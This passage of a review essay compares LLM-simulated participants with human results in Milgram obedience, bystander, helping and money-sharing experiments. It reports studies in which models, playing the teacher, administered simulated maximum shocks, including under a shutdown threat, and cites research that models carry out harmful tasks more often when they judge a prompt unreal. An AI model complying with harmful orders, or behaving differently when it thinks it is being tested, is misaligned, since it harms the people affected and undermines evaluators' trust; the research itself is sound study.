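They also gave the simulated teacher a personality. In the 2015 study by Bègue and colleagues that they use as the human benchmark, agreeable and conscientious people gave stronger shocks. In the simulations, conscientiousness made no significant difference, and more agreeable teachers stopped earlier. GPT-4o's most agreeable teachers all withdrew before 315 volts. Their average final stage was 5.5, compared with 29.4 when GPT-4o was given no personality. If these numbers refer to the 36 stages in Aher and colleagues' script, which visits some voltages twice, the average stopping point fell from about 345 volts to between 60 and 75.

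An agreeable person in Milgram's laboratory would want both to spare the learner and to avoid defying the experimenter. The human data suggest that such people usually obeyed the experimenter, but the models treated agreeableness mainly as kindness to the learner. If the hospital described its pharmacist as warm and cooperative, these models would probably make her digital twin more defiant than she is.

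Zakazov and colleagues had to leave out several models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept responding with apologies that it could not pretend, and three others could not follow the story or answer in the required format. The published results therefore cover only models that took on the role and could complete the task, and these may not be typical.

### Putting the model in the participant's place

In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) gave 11 openly available models the teacher's role directly, as an assistant teacher called Alice. A program with fixed lines played the experimenter and the learner, Bob. There were 12 buttons instead of Milgram's 30 switches. Bob called the shocks very painful at buttons 7 and 8, asked to stop at 9 and 10, and fell silent at 11. Alice had to begin each reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE"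 and could then add a comment. The experimenter had five increasingly insistent replies to refusals, to last the whole session. Milgram's experimenter, and Aher's, started again from the mildest prod at each new refusal, so a model that often hesitated would exhaust the prods sooner here.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy changed three features of this set-up:

- The program either kept Alice's earlier comments in the model's history or deleted them, leaving only "PRESSED" and "REFUSE".
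- The experimenter's last reply was either Milgram's "You have no other choice, you must go on" or a threat to shut the model down.
- The program either let the model make every choice or filled in "PRESSED" for it on every second turn.

This gave eight conditions, and each model completed each one 30 times, for 2,640 trials in total. The condition closest to Milgram's kept the comments and had no threat and no forced presses. The table shows the results for that condition, and its last column shows the effect of deleting the comments.

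| Model | Trials that reached button 12 (of 30) | Highest button in any trial | Average highest button | Trials that reached button 12, comments deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 12 | 11.9 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 12 | 10.8 | 20 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 15 | 12 | 10.4 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1 | 12 | 9.0 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 12 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 10 | 8.2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 10 | 7.4 | 18 |
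| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 11 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 8 | 5.2 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 11 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 8 | 3.5 | 0 |

In this condition, 65 of the 330 trials (about 20 percent) ended with the final shock, far below Milgram's 65 percent. Three models account for 63 of those 65 trials. The other eight models reached the final shock in 2 of their 240 trials, so the pooled rate depends heavily on which models were sampled. Across all eight conditions, the rate was higher, at 800 of 2,640 trials, or 30 percent.

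The abstract gives a different impression, saying that most models "reached or approached the final shock level before refusing". That is true of the highest button each model pressed in any of its 30 trials, since nine of the 11 models got to at least button 10 once. But a single unusual trial can determine this number. MiniMax-M2.5 counts as having reached the maximum, although on average it stopped before the second button. Milgram's condition in which participants chose the shock level themselves would also count, because one of the 40 men went to 450 volts.

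Some of the obedience may also come from how the program handled badly formatted replies. If a reply contained neither a recognisable button press nor a recognisable refusal, the program discarded it and asked again, up to ten times. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these replies were refusals, though they have not checked. In the condition nearest to Milgram's, about 40 percent of the replies from gpt-oss-20B and 38 percent of those from gpt-oss-120B were badly formatted. A model could therefore refuse in its own words, have the refusal discarded, and press the button on the next attempt, which could not happen to Milgram's participants.

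The effect of deleting the model's earlier comments is harder to compare with human behavior, because a person who objects at the seventh switch remembers objecting at the eighth, and removing that memory would change the person. In the conditions with no threat and no forced presses, DeepSeek-V3 never reached the last button while it could see its earlier comments, but reached it in 18 of 30 trials when the program removed them. This increase of 60 percentage points is larger than the 40-point drop when Milgram's experimenter gave his orders by telephone, even though deleting the comments left the experimenter, the learner and the shocks unchanged.

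Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that a history consisting mostly of the word "PRESSED" makes another "PRESSED" more likely, because language models tend to continue patterns. The comments may instead let the model build up an argument for stopping, or both explanations could be right. Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose also hiding the model's past actions, which would help test their explanation. The effect of deleting the comments was uneven. It doubled Gemma's final shocks from 15 to 30 but left four models at zero.

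The neuroscientist Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa described another experiment in a Calcalist interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. No paper with the full methods appears to be public, so his account is the only evidence. His group put two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi in the teacher's role and ran the experiment 80 times, without telling the models it was a simulation. In 79 percent of the runs, the model went to 450 volts. When asked afterwards, the models rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones.

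If a model refused on the ground that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. A model that had been answering as itself then began imitating some unspecified person, and the 79 percent includes both kinds of run. Milgram's participants never received this extra instruction when they refused.

The obedience rate of 79 percent, or about 63 of 80 runs, is 14 points above Milgram's result. The 95 percent interval for that gap is about −4 to 31 points if the runs are treated like 80 separate people, but they came from only four models. If each model had 20 runs, the same total could come from three that always obeyed and one that obeyed only 3 times. Replacing one model could then change the result a great deal. In Pihlakas and Dagohoy's study, Kimi K2.5 never pressed the last button in 240 trials, although Ben-Zion's group may have used another version of Kimi.

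DeepSeek-V3 is a more useful comparison because it appears in both kinds of experiment. When it wrote about The Teacher for Zakazov and colleagues, it behaved much like Milgram's participants. When it played Alice in the condition nearest to Milgram's, it never gave the final shock. The procedures also differ in many other ways, including the number of shocks and the form of the replies, so the role may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is a good reason not to use a model's own obedience as evidence of how obedient its simulated people will be.

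### The level of obedience and the response to pressure

So far, simulated participants have not consistently obeyed more or less than people did. But the proportion who obey in one set-up is little evidence of how much their obedience depends on the situation. Uzelac and Yang note that obedience ranged from 0 to 92.5 percent across Milgram's variations, so almost any simulated rate will resemble the human rate in some condition. For example, the simulated rate of 20 percent in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's study is close to the 22.5 percent of people who obeyed when instructed by telephone.

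Suppose a model has 65 percent of its simulated participants obey in every condition. It would match Milgram's standard result, but its amplification ratio would be zero, because the situation would have no effect on its obedience rate. Another model might start at 85 percent and fall to 45 percent when the experimenter leaves the room. Its obedience rate would be too high in both conditions, but its drop of 40 points would match the human drop.

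No published study appears to have run Milgram's variations on simulated participants and compared the changes in obedience with his. There is therefore no amplification ratio for the variations that made his experiment informative, such as moving the learner closer or adding two defiant companions. In the closest work, *CoBRA* (2025) adapts Milgram's scenario to test how models respond to different sources of authority, and *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) examines harmful compliance when one speaker has more power than the other.

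The missing experiment would be easy to run. In Aher and colleagues' simulation, a sentence placing the experimenter next to the participant appears at every voltage level. A researcher could change it to say that the experimenter gives orders by telephone, and adjust the introduction to match. With 100 simulated participants in each condition, the standard error of the drop in the model's obedience rate would be at most about 7 percentage points. Further edits could put the learner in the same room as the participant, or have a companion refuse to continue. The human estimates would remain less certain, but many of the changes in obedience that Milgram found were large enough for even a rough comparison to be useful.

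Low obedience limits what a comparison between conditions can show. Eight of Pihlakas and Dagohoy's models almost never gave the final shock in the condition nearest to Milgram's, so their obedience there could hardly fall further if the experimenter left the room. To see whether these models respond to pressure at all, a researcher would have to increase the pressure or measure how far they go, on average, before stopping.

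Even for a model that obeys 20 percent of the time, the amplification ratio could be misleading. Researchers could instead compare odds, the probability of obeying divided by the probability of refusing. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone instead of in the room, people's odds of obeying fell from 0.625/0.375 to 0.225/0.775, a factor of about 5.7. If the model's odds fell by the same factor, its obedience rate would drop from 20 to about 4 percent. That 16-point drop gives an amplification ratio of 0.4, which looks like flattening even though the odds fell by the same factor as in people. Neither measure is wrong, but researchers should report both when the model and people start from very different obedience rates.

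Pihlakas and Dagohoy's threat to shut the model down is one real change in pressure. With comments kept and no forced presses, models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 trials without the threat and 61 of 330 with it. The experimenter made the threat only after milder prompts had failed. The eight models that had rarely obeyed kept refusing long enough to receive it in nearly every trial, and they gave the final shock 5 times instead of 2. So the threat had little effect on whether models went to the end. But Milgram's experiment had no such threat, and a program may not feel the same pressure from a shutdown threat as a person would from a threat. We can therefore learn little from this result about how the same models would portray a frightened human.

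The learner's pounding also changes the situation, and the simulated participants clearly reacted to it. But the pounding comes as the voltage rises, and in the driver scenario the honking comes after 20 submersions. Without a condition in which the victim stays quiet, we cannot measure how much of the reaction is due to the victim.

### Memorised experiments

Milgram's experiment is so well known that a model's training data almost certainly includes accounts of it and its result. A simulation that comes close to Milgram's 65 percent may therefore be reproducing the published result instead of predicting behavior from the situation. Milgram asked Yale students to predict the outcome from a description alone, and they expected almost nobody to reach 450 volts. Text-davinci-002 also received a description and came much closer. The model could capture obedience more accurately than the students'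 intuitions did, but a simpler explanation is that it was trained on six decades of writing about Milgram.

The model may have memorised the general outcome of Milgram's experiment without the exact figures. If it had copied his numbers, we would expect about 65 percent obedience and refusals spread over several switches. Instead, 75 percent obeyed and most refusals came at one point. This looks more like the result of learning that most people obeyed and some stopped when the victim protested.

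The driver scenario removes the obvious clues to Milgram's experiment, but Aher and colleagues acknowledge that it still resembles the experiment at its core. The experimenter uses nearly the same prods, ending with "you have no other choice, you must go on", and a model could recognise Milgram's experiment from that line alone. The 75 percent result in this scenario doesn't depend on shocks, Yale or a memory test, but it may still reflect memorisation.

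In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested more directly how naming a famous experiment affects a model, though not with Milgram's. His clearest result comes from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. People go along with them in roughly a third of such trials. Bose had five scripted participants give the wrong answer and then asked the model. He told the model in some prompts that this was a replication of Asch's experiment, and in others that it was a routine group task. He also wrote a version with strings of invented symbols instead of lines.

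gpt-oss-120B never followed the group unless the prompt named Asch's experiment. When the prompt named it, the model gave the wrong answer in 83.3 percent of trials with lines and 39.2 percent of trials with invented symbols. It often stated the correct answer first, then changed it to agree with the group. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

Bose uses a human baseline of about 37 percent. If we ignore mistakes that people or the model would make alone, gpt-oss-120B's amplification ratio when judging lines is about 2.3 if the prompt names Asch and zero if it doesn't. A researcher who ran only one version of the prompt could conclude either that the model greatly exaggerates conformity or that it doesn't conform at all.

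The models may also conform because the prompt contains the word "conformity", rather than because they recognize Asch's experiment. Bose does not settle this, but suggests giving a task the wrong label to see whether the model follows the label or the task. The effect of familiar material also differed between models. When he named the experiment and also told the model that it was warm, cooperative and valued group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2 percent of trials with lines but only 3.8 percent with invented symbols. gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7 percent of trials with lines and 85.8 percent with symbols. Llama's drop is what we would expect if it had memorized a particular experiment, while gpt-oss-120B seems to have applied something more general.

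If the models in Zakazov and colleagues' simulation were simply repeating research on personality and obedience, they should have made agreeable teachers give stronger shocks. They made them give weaker ones, so at least that part of their behaviour did not come from the memorised finding. Zakazov and colleagues also argue that memorisation is not a concern because they ask how The Teacher would behave, not what psychologists think is right. That argument is weak, since a model can use Milgram's results to describe a fictional teacher.

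Milgram's variations would also provide a partial test of whether a model is recalling his results. A model that remembered only the famous 65 percent would keep obedience near that level when the experimenter left the room. If its obedience fell as much as people's did, the model might have learned how authority works, or it might have read Milgram's less famous results as well. To tell which, researchers need human data from a new situation, which the model cannot have seen. Ethics committees would not allow another Milgram experiment, but they might allow a milder one, such as one in which an experimenter presses people to continue a tedious or slightly embarrassing task.

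### Is the victim real?

Milgram's critics have long asked whether his participants believed in the shocks, and the archival analysis that Dolan reports found that those who did were more willing to stop. The same question arises for models, but whose belief matters depends on the model's role. When a model simulates Mr. Lopez, it matters whether Mr. Lopez believes that the learner is suffering. The model can treat the scene as fiction and still write him correctly, just as a novelist can. Sometimes, however, the text reveals that the scene is fiction. In one driver record, Mr. Tran "breaks character" before he refuses to submerge the driver again, a phrase that fits an actor but not someone who thinks that a woman is suffocating in the next room.

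When the model itself plays the teacher, there is no victim, and a model that treats the exchange as a game has no clear reason to refuse. High obedience might show only that the model treated the prompt as a test. Ben-Zion's group did not tell their models that it was a simulation, but the models may still not have treated the student as real. Telling a model to imagine being human makes it even more likely to treat the scenario as fiction. Bose cites research in which reasoning models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they identified the prompt as unreal.

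To test whether a model believes the victim is real, researchers could run the same scenario with and without signs of a real victim and measure how much obedience changes. This would be better than asking the model afterwards, because its answer might depend on the wording of the question, and Milgram's own participants may not have reported their beliefs accurately. For an imitation model, researchers could instead vary what the simulated participant believes, for example by having Mr. Lopez notice that the learner's screams come from a tape recorder. The archival analysis suggests that he should then be more willing to continue.

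## Do simulated participants help as people do?

Researchers have simulated helping far less often than obedience. Only one published study seems to have rerun the experiment in which a student hears, over an intercom, someone having a seizure, and nobody seems to have published a simulation of the experiment with hurried seminarians. Bose says he still plans to run a bystander experiment. There is more evidence on how models share money, but giving away a few dollars is a much milder form of help than going to a stranger's aid.

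### The simulated seizure

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, reran the seizure experiment with Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024. They created 26 simulated participants, each with the persona of a university student and a random personality, and put them in groups of two, three or six, including the victim. Each group talked normally for one round, and one member had a seizure in the second. Reaction time means little for a program, so instead of being timed, each participant chose six actions in order from a defined set.

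The simplest version of the software gave the model a memory and had it make plans and reflect on events. Dong and colleagues then added modules. One tracked emotions and moods, another had the model imagine how events might turn out, and a third had it reflect on its own character and on how others saw it. The table shows how many participants helped in each version and the amplification ratio for the change from no other listeners to four.

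| | No other listener | One other | Four others | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 62% | 31% | |
| Simplest version | 100% | 96% | 100% | 0 |
| With emotions | 92% | 88% | 88% | 0.07 |
| With self-reflection | 92% | 85% | 77% | 0.28 |
| With imagined outcomes | 100% | 62% | 38% | 1.15 |
| Full version | 92% | 69% | 31% | 1.13 |

The paper's appendix also gives average response times of 52, 93 and 166 seconds for the three group sizes. Darley and Latané measured these times in people, and the simulation has no equivalent.

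Every version used the same language model, Llama-3-70B, but the effect of other listeners ranged from none to slightly larger than in people. Because the effect depended on the software around the model, we can't tell from this experiment whether the model itself exaggerates or weakens the bystander effect.

The full version's close match is also weaker evidence than it looks. The human percentages are consistent with only 13 people in each of the two extreme conditions, which would give the human drop of 54 points a margin of error of about 32 points. Dong and colleagues report averages over ten runs, but every simulated rate in the table matches a whole number of participants out of 26, which would be unlikely if the rates were averages. If each rate comes from 26 answers, the simulated 31 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points.

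Dong and colleagues also knew the human result in advance. In another simulation, they tested how payment changes people's opinion of a dull task, and at first the simulated participants didn't respond to the payment. Dong and colleagues then added a line to the prompt about when an activity is worth doing, and reported a successful replication. They describe no such change to the seizure experiment, but Llama-3-70B's training data almost certainly included text about the bystander effect. Asking the model to imagine what happens next when someone collapses in front of an audience might lead it to repeat the textbook result.

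In a less familiar extension, they made one participant the leader of each group and found that group size no longer had a significant effect. Most leaders organised the others, and two-thirds of them at first gave orders without acting directly. This would be a good prediction to test on people, but nobody has done so.

### When almost everyone helps

The simplest version of the software shows a ceiling problem. If nearly all simulated participants help when they are alone, adding other listeners can't raise the rate of helping and may barely lower it. The model would then seem less affected by the situation than people are, even if the effect is just as strong.

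The hurry experiment makes a good numerical example. Lateness cut the seminarians' odds of helping from 63/37 to 10/90, a factor of about 15. Now suppose that it cuts a model's odds by exactly the same factor. What we would see depends on where the model starts:

| | Helps with time to spare | Helps when late | Drop in points | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63% | 10% | 53 | |
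| Model A (invented) | 90% | 37% | 53 | 1.00 |
| Model B (invented) | 98% | 76% | 22 | 0.41 |
| Model C (invented) | 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.4 | 0.03 |

In 100 runs of each condition, model C would probably help every time when it had time to spare and fail to help once or twice when it was late. A researcher would wrongly conclude that hurry doesn't affect it. If helping were harder, perhaps because the man's need was less obvious or stopping meant missing an exam, the same model might help 63 percent of the time when unhurried and 10 percent when late. A hospital could make the same mistake with its pharmacist's digital twin by testing it only on plainly dangerous prescriptions. The twin would refuse them all, whatever the pressure, and the hospital would learn nothing about the borderline cases where pressure matters.

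A model that always helps might really be unaffected by pressure. To test this, researchers need scenarios in which it helps about half the time without pressure. With open models, they can also record the probability of the helping answer, which can fall from 99.9 to 98.5 percent without changing any reply.

The amplification ratio can also mislead when very few simulated participants agree. Dong and colleagues simulated the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people agree to a large request more readily after granting a small one. In the original study, 52.8 percent of housewives who had first answered a few questions about soap agreed to let a group of strangers spend two hours listing everything in their cupboards, compared with 22.2 percent of those who received only the large request. In the simplest version of the software, the rates were 8.3 and 2.8 percent, and the simulated housewives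 cited privacy and security as reasons for refusing. The amplification ratio is only 0.18, although the odds changed by a factor of about 3, not far from the factor of 4 in people. But only three of 36 participants agreed in one group and one of 36 in the other, so the difference could easily be chance. The full version gave 55.6 and 5.6 percent, a larger change than in people.

A one-sentence persona can also make a model comply almost always or almost never, which leaves little or no room for the situation to affect its behaviour. Bose had a scripted peer make a burdensome request of gpt-oss-120B, sometimes after doing it a favour. With the warm, cooperative persona from his conformity test, the model agreed every time, and with a sceptical, independent one it almost never did. The favour made no difference with either persona. Without a persona, the favour increased compliance in one version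 of the task and reduced it in another.

### Sharing money

In a dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (2024), Ma had ten models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3.1, play 10,000 trials each. Every trial had a random persona, with details such as age, income, occupation and personality type, and a random situation. The recipient could be a friend, a stranger, or a stranger whom the player would meet afterwards. In some trials, the player could take money as well as give it, and the stake ranged from 10 to 100 dollars.

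Ma compared the direction of each effect with the direction earlier studies had found in people. Across ten models and four features of the situation, the models moved significantly in the human direction in 26 of 40 comparisons, or 65 percent. For the eight personal characteristics on which the human studies agree, they did so in 32 of 80, or 40 percent. The gap was clearest in GPT-4o. Like people, it gave more to a stranger it would meet afterwards and less when it could also take, but none of the eight personal characteristics had a significant effect. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, matched people on seven of the eight.

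These models therefore followed the situation more reliably than they followed the person. But Ma tested only the direction of effects, so we can't tell whether the models moved too far or too little. The comparison is also uneven because Ma discarded trials in which the amounts didn't add up. This left the smallest Qwen model with only 535 trials, so a real effect could easily go undetected. The effect of stake size was unreliable even in direction, with five models following people and three going significantly the other way.

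The models' gifts were also distributed differently from people's. Most models usually gave either nothing or half. In earlier studies, 36 percent of people gave nothing, 17 percent gave half, 5 percent gave everything and the remaining 42 percent or so gave some other amount.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) allows us to compare how much the stake affects offers from models and from people. In an ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing. Andersen and colleagues had run this game in villages in northeast India, with stakes from 20 rupees to 20,000, about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stake grew, people offered a smaller share. Polachek and colleagues gave ten models nearly the same instructions. The table compares the average share offered at the lowest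 and highest stakes that people faced.

| | Share offered at 20 rupees | Share offered at 20,000 rupees | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.2% | 12.1% | |
| Opus 4.1 | 22.8% | 13.5% | 0.77 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5% | 30.0% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7% | 41.8% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8% | 36.9% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 28.1% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9% | 0.1% | 0.48 |
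| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3% | 2.9% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 | 16.7% | 25.3% | −0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5% | 28.1% | −1.62 |

The names are those in the paper, but its list of model identifiers suggests that "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" was Opus 4.5.

Eight of the ten models lowered their offers as the stake rose, though all by less than people did, and the other two raised theirs. Only 24 people made offers at the highest stake, so the human drop of 12 points could be anywhere from about 7 to 17, and the five largest drops among the models are just inside that range. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also limited by a floor. Its initial offers were so low that they could fall by only 5.9 points, and they fell by nearly that much.

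Comparing only the lowest and highest stakes also makes the models' offers look more orderly than they were. People's offers fell each time the stakes rose, while Opus 4.1's went from 23 percent to 37, then 8, then 13.5. When Polachek and colleagues fitted a regression to all the stakes, including an extra one of 200,000 rupees, the stakes affected each model's offers at most half as much as they affected people's.

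That regression pooled two versions of the prompt. Both began with a sentence asking the model to respond as if it were human, and one repeated that sentence just before the model answered. The repetition removed nearly all of Opus 4.1's sensitivity to the stake. The estimated stake effect was −0.019 without the repetition, almost the same as the human −0.020, and −0.002 with it.

The models also reacted to existing wealth, which made no detectable difference to people. Some of Andersen's participants had earned an average of 493 rupees in an earlier task, and they offered about the same share as the others. When the prompt included 493 rupees of existing wealth, nine of the ten models offered less. The estimated reduction was about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5. The same models could underreact to the stake and overreact to wealth, so there is good reason to doubt any single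 figure for a model's sensitivity.

Polachek and colleagues also had the models play the dictator game, in which the recipient can't reject the offer. People typically offer more in the ultimatum game, where a low offer might be rejected. Only five of the ten models did so, and one of those, GPT-3.5 Turbo, offered less in the ultimatum game at the highest stake. Kimi K1.5 gave an average of about 35 percent in the dictator game but offered about 5 percent in the ultimatum game. The instructions may partly explain these results, because both versions include an argument for offering as little as possible, and the argument is longer in the ultimatum version. Andersen and colleagues didn't run a dictator game, so only the direction of the difference between games can be compared with people.

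### Paying to punish unfairness

In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to 104 people and to 104 participants simulated by each of five models. In one task, participants could stand up for someone at their own expense. They watched one player divide 30 dollars with another, and could either accept the split and receive 10 dollars or give up part of that money to wipe out the first player's earnings.

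People punished less often when the split was fairer and when punishing cost more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o distinguished fair from unfair splits more sharply than people did. They rarely punished fair splits, but punished very unfair ones more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 often punished unfair splits and, unlike people, largely ignored the cost. Llama-3-8B also punished often but distinguished less between the conditions, and Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished.

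The distinction in the GPT models may be sharp partly because Zhou and colleagues had each model always give its most likely answer, which can turn a gradual human response into an abrupt one.

The same study measured how incentives affect people's willingness to help. Participants rated their willingness in six everyday situations, such as volunteering, donating and recycling, and rated it again after reading about a policy. Economic incentives strongly affected people's ratings. Among the models, only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave higher ratings in all six situations, but their ratings changed less than people's did.

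### What is a stated choice worth?

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that the models gave up nothing by helping. They only said they would help a stranger, or gave away money that didn't exist, whereas the villagers in India were playing for real money.

Models give up nothing real when they share money, which may explain some of their generosity. But this is true of every model, so it can't explain why they differ so much. In the ultimatum game, people offered an average of 19 percent. Five models offered clearly more, from 28 to 45 percent, while Kimi K1.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered between 2 and 6 percent.

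Zhou and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because their human participants, like the models, only said what they would do. On a seven-point scale of willingness to help, people averaged 4.23, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.88, and the other four models were between 3.76 and 4.13. Most of these models didn't claim to be more helpful than people did, which is some evidence against the idea that models exaggerate their kindness more than people do. But the study didn't measure what the 104 people would do if they met someone who needed help.

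People may well overstate their helping when the question is hypothetical. The students who misjudged Milgram's experiment are only indirect evidence of this, because they were predicting other people's obedience, not their own helping. The best test would compare people who face the situation, people who only read about it, and a model. Suppose that 95 percent of readers said they would help the seizure victim if nobody else could hear, and 90 percent if four others could. A model that gave the same answers would match what readers said they would do, with an amplification ratio of 1, but would greatly understate how much bystanders affected the people who actually heard the seizure, with a ratio of about 0.09.

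A written scenario can also remove what makes a situation affect people. Some of the seminarians who were running late hadn't taken in what they saw, but a prompt that describes a man groaning in a doorway points him out to the model, so hurry can affect only the decision whether to help. A better simulation would mention the man in passing, among the other details of the walk, and leave the model to pick him out.

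## Across many experiments, are simulated effects too large, and why?

In many psychology experiments, people only read a short scenario and answer questions about it, with one detail of the scenario changed between conditions. Researchers can give a model exactly the same text, and they have compared people and models this way for more than a thousand effects, mostly with models from 2023 and 2024. Simulated effects are usually in the same direction as human ones and are usually larger. How much of that excess is exaggeration depends on whether the researchers measured it in raw or standardised units.

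### Published experiments

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, took 156 experiments from 50 articles drawn at random from five psychology and management journals. They left out studies that required physical behaviour, personal memories or group interaction, so the sample contains little of the live pressure in the obedience and hurry experiments. They gave the original materials to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, simulated as many participants as each original study had, and showed each one only one condition. They counted an effect as reproduced if it was again statistically significant and had the same direction as in people. The table separates main effects, where one factor changes the answers, from interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

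| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 72.7% | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| Interactions reproduced | 45.7% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Significant main effects where the original found none | 67.8% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| Average effect in people (Fisher's z) | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.265 |
| Average effect in the model (Fisher's z) | 0.515 | 0.858 | 0.634 |
| Raw difference between conditions, compared with people | +147% | +271% | +234% |
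| Spread of answers, compared with people | −45% | −52% | −44% |

Fisher's z is a rescaled correlation between condition and answer. Because it is standardised, variance compression inflates it, so Cui and colleagues compared the raw differences and the spreads separately (last two rows). Simulated answers varied only about half as much as people's, but the raw differences were also larger, averaging about 2.5 times the human ones in GPT-4 and 3.7 times in Claude. Cui and colleagues conclude that these larger differences contribute more to the oversized effects than the narrower spread does.

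Their two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, though. If GPT-4's raw differences were 2.5 times the human ones and its spread was 55 percent of the human one, its standardised effects should be about 4.5 times as large, but the z values imply that they are only about twice as large. The percentages are probably averages over individual effects, which give great weight to effects that are tiny in people. An effect of 0.05 in people and 0.30 in the model counts as a 500 percent increase, while an effect that the model halves counts as only a 50 percent decrease. The z averages also treat effects in the wrong direction as negative, which lowers them. Together, the z values and the spreads imply raw ratios of about 1.1 for GPT-4, 1.4 for DeepSeek and 1.7 for Claude. The data therefore suggest some real exaggeration, but GPT-4's could be anything from slight to severe.

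Published human effects tend to be larger than the true ones because journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results. If that happened here, the models exaggerated the true human effects by more than these ratios.

A narrower spread of answers could produce many of the significant results that models give where the original studies found no significant effect. Suppose a study has 100 people in each condition, their answers have a standard deviation of 1, and the averages differ by 0.2. The test statistic is 0.2/√(2/100), or about 1.4, which falls short of the usual threshold of about 2. If a model shows the same difference but its answers have a standard deviation of 0.55, the statistic is about 2.6, which is significant. A researcher who used the model to decide which effects exist would be misled about what a human study of that size would find, even though the model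 did not exaggerate the difference.

### Survey experiments

*Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., *Nature*, July 2026) provides better evidence of exaggeration. It covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results. GPT-4 received profiles of fictional participants, including age, education, ethnicity and party, and predicted how each would answer in a given condition. Ashokkumar and colleagues then compared the simulated answers across conditions.

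The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, at about 0.85 in a 2024 version of the study by Hewitt and colleagues, according to Hullman and colleagues. The correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study. This factor appears to be in raw units because the predicted effects come from comparing answers between conditions, though the abstract does not give the units. If so, the typical amplification ratio is about 2, and variance compression cannot explain it.

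People who forecast the results of these experiments also overestimated the effects, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz. Their pooled forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's. GPT-4 may therefore resemble someone predicting the experiment more than someone taking part in it. Its predictions correlated less well with the results across 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large studies that each test many interventions at once), though about as well as the pooled forecasts of experts.

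### A newer model and two small ones

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, April 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.2, along with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B. It used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw only the headlines, while others also saw a label with an AI system's verdict, ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". For each human rating, Hoq and Weninger wrote a prompt containing the participant's political affiliation and any other known details, the headline, and the label if there was one. They had each model always give its most likely answer.

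The labels' average effect, standardised as a share of variance, was .003 in people, .002 in GPT-5.2, .001 in Gemma and .168 in Llama. When converted into standardised differences, Llama's effect was about eight times the human one, while those of GPT-5.2 and Gemma were somewhat smaller than the human one.

"Inaccurate" and "Accurate" push ratings in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel in the average, and the tiny human figure understates how strongly people responded. Hoq and Weninger also compared raw rating changes for 63 combinations of headline, political group and label. GPT-5.2's changes correlated .86 with people's and were similar in size. Gemma's followed the human pattern nearly as well but were too small. Llama distinguished less between the combinations and had an overall bias, which may be why so little cancelled in its average.

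The effect of political affiliation is easier to interpret because it is in rating points. People rated headlines that favoured their own side 0.50 points higher than those that favoured the other side. The gap was 0.43 points in GPT-5.2, 0.18 in Gemma and zero in Llama. In the same experiment, Llama exaggerated the effect of the label but showed no effect of political affiliation. GPT-5.2's good match is encouraging and shows that a large model does not necessarily exaggerate when a small one does. However, it comes from one experiment on one kind of judgment.

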